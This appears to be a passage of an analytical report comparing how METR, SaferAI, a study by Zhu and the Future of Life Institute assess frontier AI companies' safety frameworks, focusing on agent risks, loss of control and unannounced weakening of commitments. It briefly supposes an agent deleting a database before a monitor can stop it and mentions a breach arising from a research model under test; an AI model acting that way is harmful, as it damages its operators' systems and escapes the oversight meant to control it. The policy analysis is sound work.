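METR takes the simplest approach. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it lists what each framework contains and gives no scores. The December 2025 edition shows how unevenly twelve companies covered agent risks:

- Six listed AI research as a threat: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, which develops coding models.
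- Three listed misalignment or loss of control: Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI.
- Only Magic listed autonomous replication as a threat in its own right.
- Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA listed none of these, although NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on how autonomous a model is.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also recorded provisions on misalignment and replication that were new in 2025, again without grading them.

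An inventory like this is hard to dispute, but it treats very different clauses as equivalent. Microsoft's four levels of autonomy and Amazon's single threshold for fully automated research both count as covering AI research. METR also found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but that is weak evidence of whether anyone could stop a launch.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

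*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how strong the commitments are. The researchers drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored the same twelve companies on each. They are from SaferAI, the nonprofit that criticised Anthropic's 2024 revision.

A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 50% if the framework deals with it moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

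Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, though the authors disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company could in principle reach three times the median score by copying promises its competitors had already made. That may be a little optimistic, since companies outside the five with the most capable models set the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and an ambitious promise may be easier to make if a company's models are unlikely to require it to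 act on that promise.

The median score for "assurance processes", the category most relevant to agents, was 6%. These processes are meant to provide evidence that a model won't cause harm through its own behaviour. OpenAI scored highest with 30%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. By comparison, Amazon scored 74% for the security measures that protect its models from theft. Security teams can draw on decades of cybersecurity work, but nobody has yet established how to show that a capable model is trustworthy.

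OpenAI earned much of its credit for describing what a safe model would look like. One description is a model that cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues point out that this is a goal rather than a measurable threshold. The goal is also awkward for an agent product, which customers buy because it can carry out tasks by itself.

### Why the overall scores are a poor guide to agents

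Meta scored higher than Microsoft in this study, even though the assessed version of Meta's framework had no threshold for autonomy and Microsoft's had four levels. Meta earned its points mainly by describing in detail how an attack using AI might unfold.

The study's more specific scores also need careful reading. OpenAI got the highest mark for classifying known risks, 63%, partly because it divides autonomy into several kinds of risk, which the study calls "tracked subcategories". But long-range autonomy and replication were only Research Categories by then, so OpenAI got credit for naming risks it had recently stopped treating as grounds for holding back a model.

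Stelling and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They scored only what companies wrote, so a careless company with a detailed document scores higher than a careful one with a vague document. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for having a clear threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

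The scores are also out of date. They cover Meta's first framework, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, so they don't reflect the duties on loss of control that Google and Meta added in April 2026.

SaferAI has narrowed the evidence it uses for its ratings. The first round, in October 2024, also considered system cards and published research. SaferAI later dropped this evidence because large companies publish more of it, and because a paper may describe a single experiment that the company never repeated. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in SaferAI's 2025 ratings than in the first round, perhaps partly because of this change.

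### Measuring silent revisions

Zhu asks whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would learn what had changed. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and sorted the material changes into three groups. A change is announced if the account identifies it and states its direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, without making the direction clear. It is silent if the account doesn't mention it.

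There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose Fernhill, the invented company from earlier, makes ten material changes to its framework. Its changelog clearly describes four, covers three with the line "we updated our monitoring provisions", and omits three. The strict rate is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

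The rate depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. If one of the omitted changes affected three separate commitments, Fernhill would have twelve changes, and the strict rate would rise to 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, with the same changelog. Zhu repeated the calculation with whole sections as the unit to see how much this mattered.

| Unit | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 64% | 30% |
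| Sections of a framework | 49% | 20% |

The first row covers 392 material changes in eight revisions. The strict rate ranged from 48% for version 3.1 of Google's framework to 86% for Microsoft's 2026 revision. Longer explanations did not clearly help. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unclear, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about that.

These figures exclude two groups of revisions. xAI published no account of any revision, so its rate is undefined, and a ranking by silent revision rate would leave out the company that disclosed least. Anthropic has published redlines, which are copies with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, and Zhu counts the silent revision rate for those five as zero. He tested this on version 3.1 of the policy, where the redline showed all five material changes. The accompanying written summaries alone would have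 left two of them unclear.

### Did commitments on autonomy get weaker?

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48%. Additions are important for agents because Meta introduced its loss-of-control thresholds as new commitments. Its 2026 revision alone contained 57 new commitments.

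The share of weakenings also varied greatly between revisions. In OpenAI's version 2, which demoted autonomy and replication, 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments were weakenings. Weakenings were the majority in all but three revisions. One exception was an xAI update with only four material changes. The other two were Meta's version 2 and Google's version 3.1, which both set firmer consequences for loss of control. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that developers were not loosening everything at once.

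Zhu doesn't calculate a rate for autonomy clauses. For triggers and thresholds of every kind, the strict rate was 60% and the lenient rate 18%, so companies usually mentioned that a threshold had changed but often didn't say how. A few of the individual changes do concern agent risks:

- Zhu classed Google's removal of the example figure from its AI research threshold as a partially announced weakening, because the announcement said only that the definitions were sharper.
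- Naver had aimed to test for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if a model's performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this schedule with assessments before and after launch. Its press release mentioned the change, which makes it an announced weakening.
- Anthropic revised the automated research tier in its compliance framework on 8 June 2026 and again on 24 July, but outsiders cannot compare the wording because the earlier texts are among those it withdrew.

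Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, but on the lenient measure the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore hardly more likely to leave out a weakening altogether than a strengthening, but they were more likely to describe it vaguely.

### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model first coded the 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. He later had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined every commitment where any run differed from his own codes. No other person coded the commitments independently.

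Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on how clearly a company had announced them. Agreement on clarity was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The true figure could easily be several points away from 64%, but the error would have to be much larger for companies to be disclosing most of their changes clearly.

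The choice of Claude is another concern because its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. Without Anthropic's revisions, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 67%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, collects similar evidence less formally. Its AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu notes that it has no overall measure of how common unannounced edits are, but it is still useful for finding out when a particular clause changed.

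### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Its July edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including whistleblowing, safety research and harm that products have already caused. Seven outside experts graded the evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

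Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. For the frameworks alone, the experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These framework grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's work, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

Grades were much worse for "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling advanced AI and measures to detect misaligned models used inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The experts acknowledged that Meta had begun to address loss of control, but considered the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

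One outside tracker objected that companies rely too heavily on looking for signs of problems inside a model, since detecting a problem does not prevent it. The same objection could apply to agents, because a monitor that detects an agent deleting a database is useful only if it can stop the agent in time.

OpenAI had also disclosed that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after the company had used it widely in-house for a period. The experts criticised this based on evidence collected a month before OpenAI began treating the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. That breach came from a research model under test rather than from ordinary staff use, but both risks arose before any launch.

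### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French developer, came last in the index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company objected that the method penalises open models. Anyone can download Mistral's models, and the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

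This argument has some merit, particularly for agents, since the business that deploys one often controls its permissions and monitoring. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. A company can release its models openly and still publish the tests it runs before release. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had failed to keep that promise.

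Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A panel less worried about these risks would probably have given higher grades, but it seems less likely to have put Mistral near the top.

### Why the verdicts differ

Trackers reached different conclusions about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Zhu found that 56 of the 60 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, and that Anthropic did not clearly identify 58 of all 86 material changes in its account of the revision. Stelling and colleagues, who did not score this version, cite it as an example of a company explaining a revision openly. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts thought version 3.0 had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. Yet the institute's grade for Anthropic's framework rose to a B-, from a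 C+ in its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

Most of these judgments are compatible. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but said little about many of the smaller changes. A policy can also become weaker and still be more detailed than any rival policy.

The higher grade is more puzzling, because the experts are supposed to grade against a fixed standard. They praised Anthropic's plans for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which may have outweighed the lost commitments. One member of the panel was also new, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a small change doesn't mean much.

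The table below compares the trackers' judgments of companies with agent products. The fourth column gives, for the revision named, the share of material changes to existing commitments that Zhu classed as weakenings, removals or relocations. The framework grades date from December 2025 to July 2026.

| Company | Agent risks listed by METR, December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Weakened, according to Zhu | Institute's grade for framework | Institute's grade for existential safety |
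|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research | 34% | 93% (version 3.0) | C+ to B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | 33% | 94% (version 2) | C+ to C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, misalignment | 20% | 38% (version 3.1) | C+ to C | D |
| Meta | None | 21% | 46% (version 2) | D+ to C- | F |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | 18% | 69% (2026) | Not graded | Not graded |
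| Amazon | AI research | 18% | No revision | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Loss of control | 16% | 71% (June 2026) | D+ to D | F |

Google DeepMind's results look the strangest. It covered more agent risks than any other company in the table, and its latest revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, yet its grade fell and its overall score was mediocre. The experts wanted to know who at Google could block a launch. Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary", which leave it free to decide what to do about the risks its framework covers.

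Trackers disagree even on which companies have promised to pause development. METR lists eight with conditions for halting it, including Google DeepMind but not xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score for such commitments, only 50%, to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. xAI had written that it "may" temporarily shut a system down, which counts as a promise only if read generously. Readers who care mainly about agents will therefore learn more from the individual findings on autonomy and loss of control than from any overall ranking.

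### What the ratings can tell us about timing

These trackers measure the content of frameworks, how they change and how companies behave. We have to infer from their evidence whether a framework came before or after an agent, because a clause's score does not show when it was written. An early clause can score low if it has little effect. OpenAI's autonomy levels preceded Operator by more than a year but did not constrain it. A company can also score high for an excellent rule that it wrote months after its product went on sale.

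Stelling and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in a footnote about xAI. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The finished framework, published 42 days later, omitted those thresholds.

xAI's removal of the thresholds is more troubling than Anthropic's decision to drop its replication trigger a week before releasing computer use, because xAI's model had already passed the relevant level. That still doesn't prove xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. The draft probably didn't apply to that model, and xAI may have decided that the tests were poor measures of real danger. xAI didn't publish an explanation for the revision, so outsiders can't tell why it made the change.
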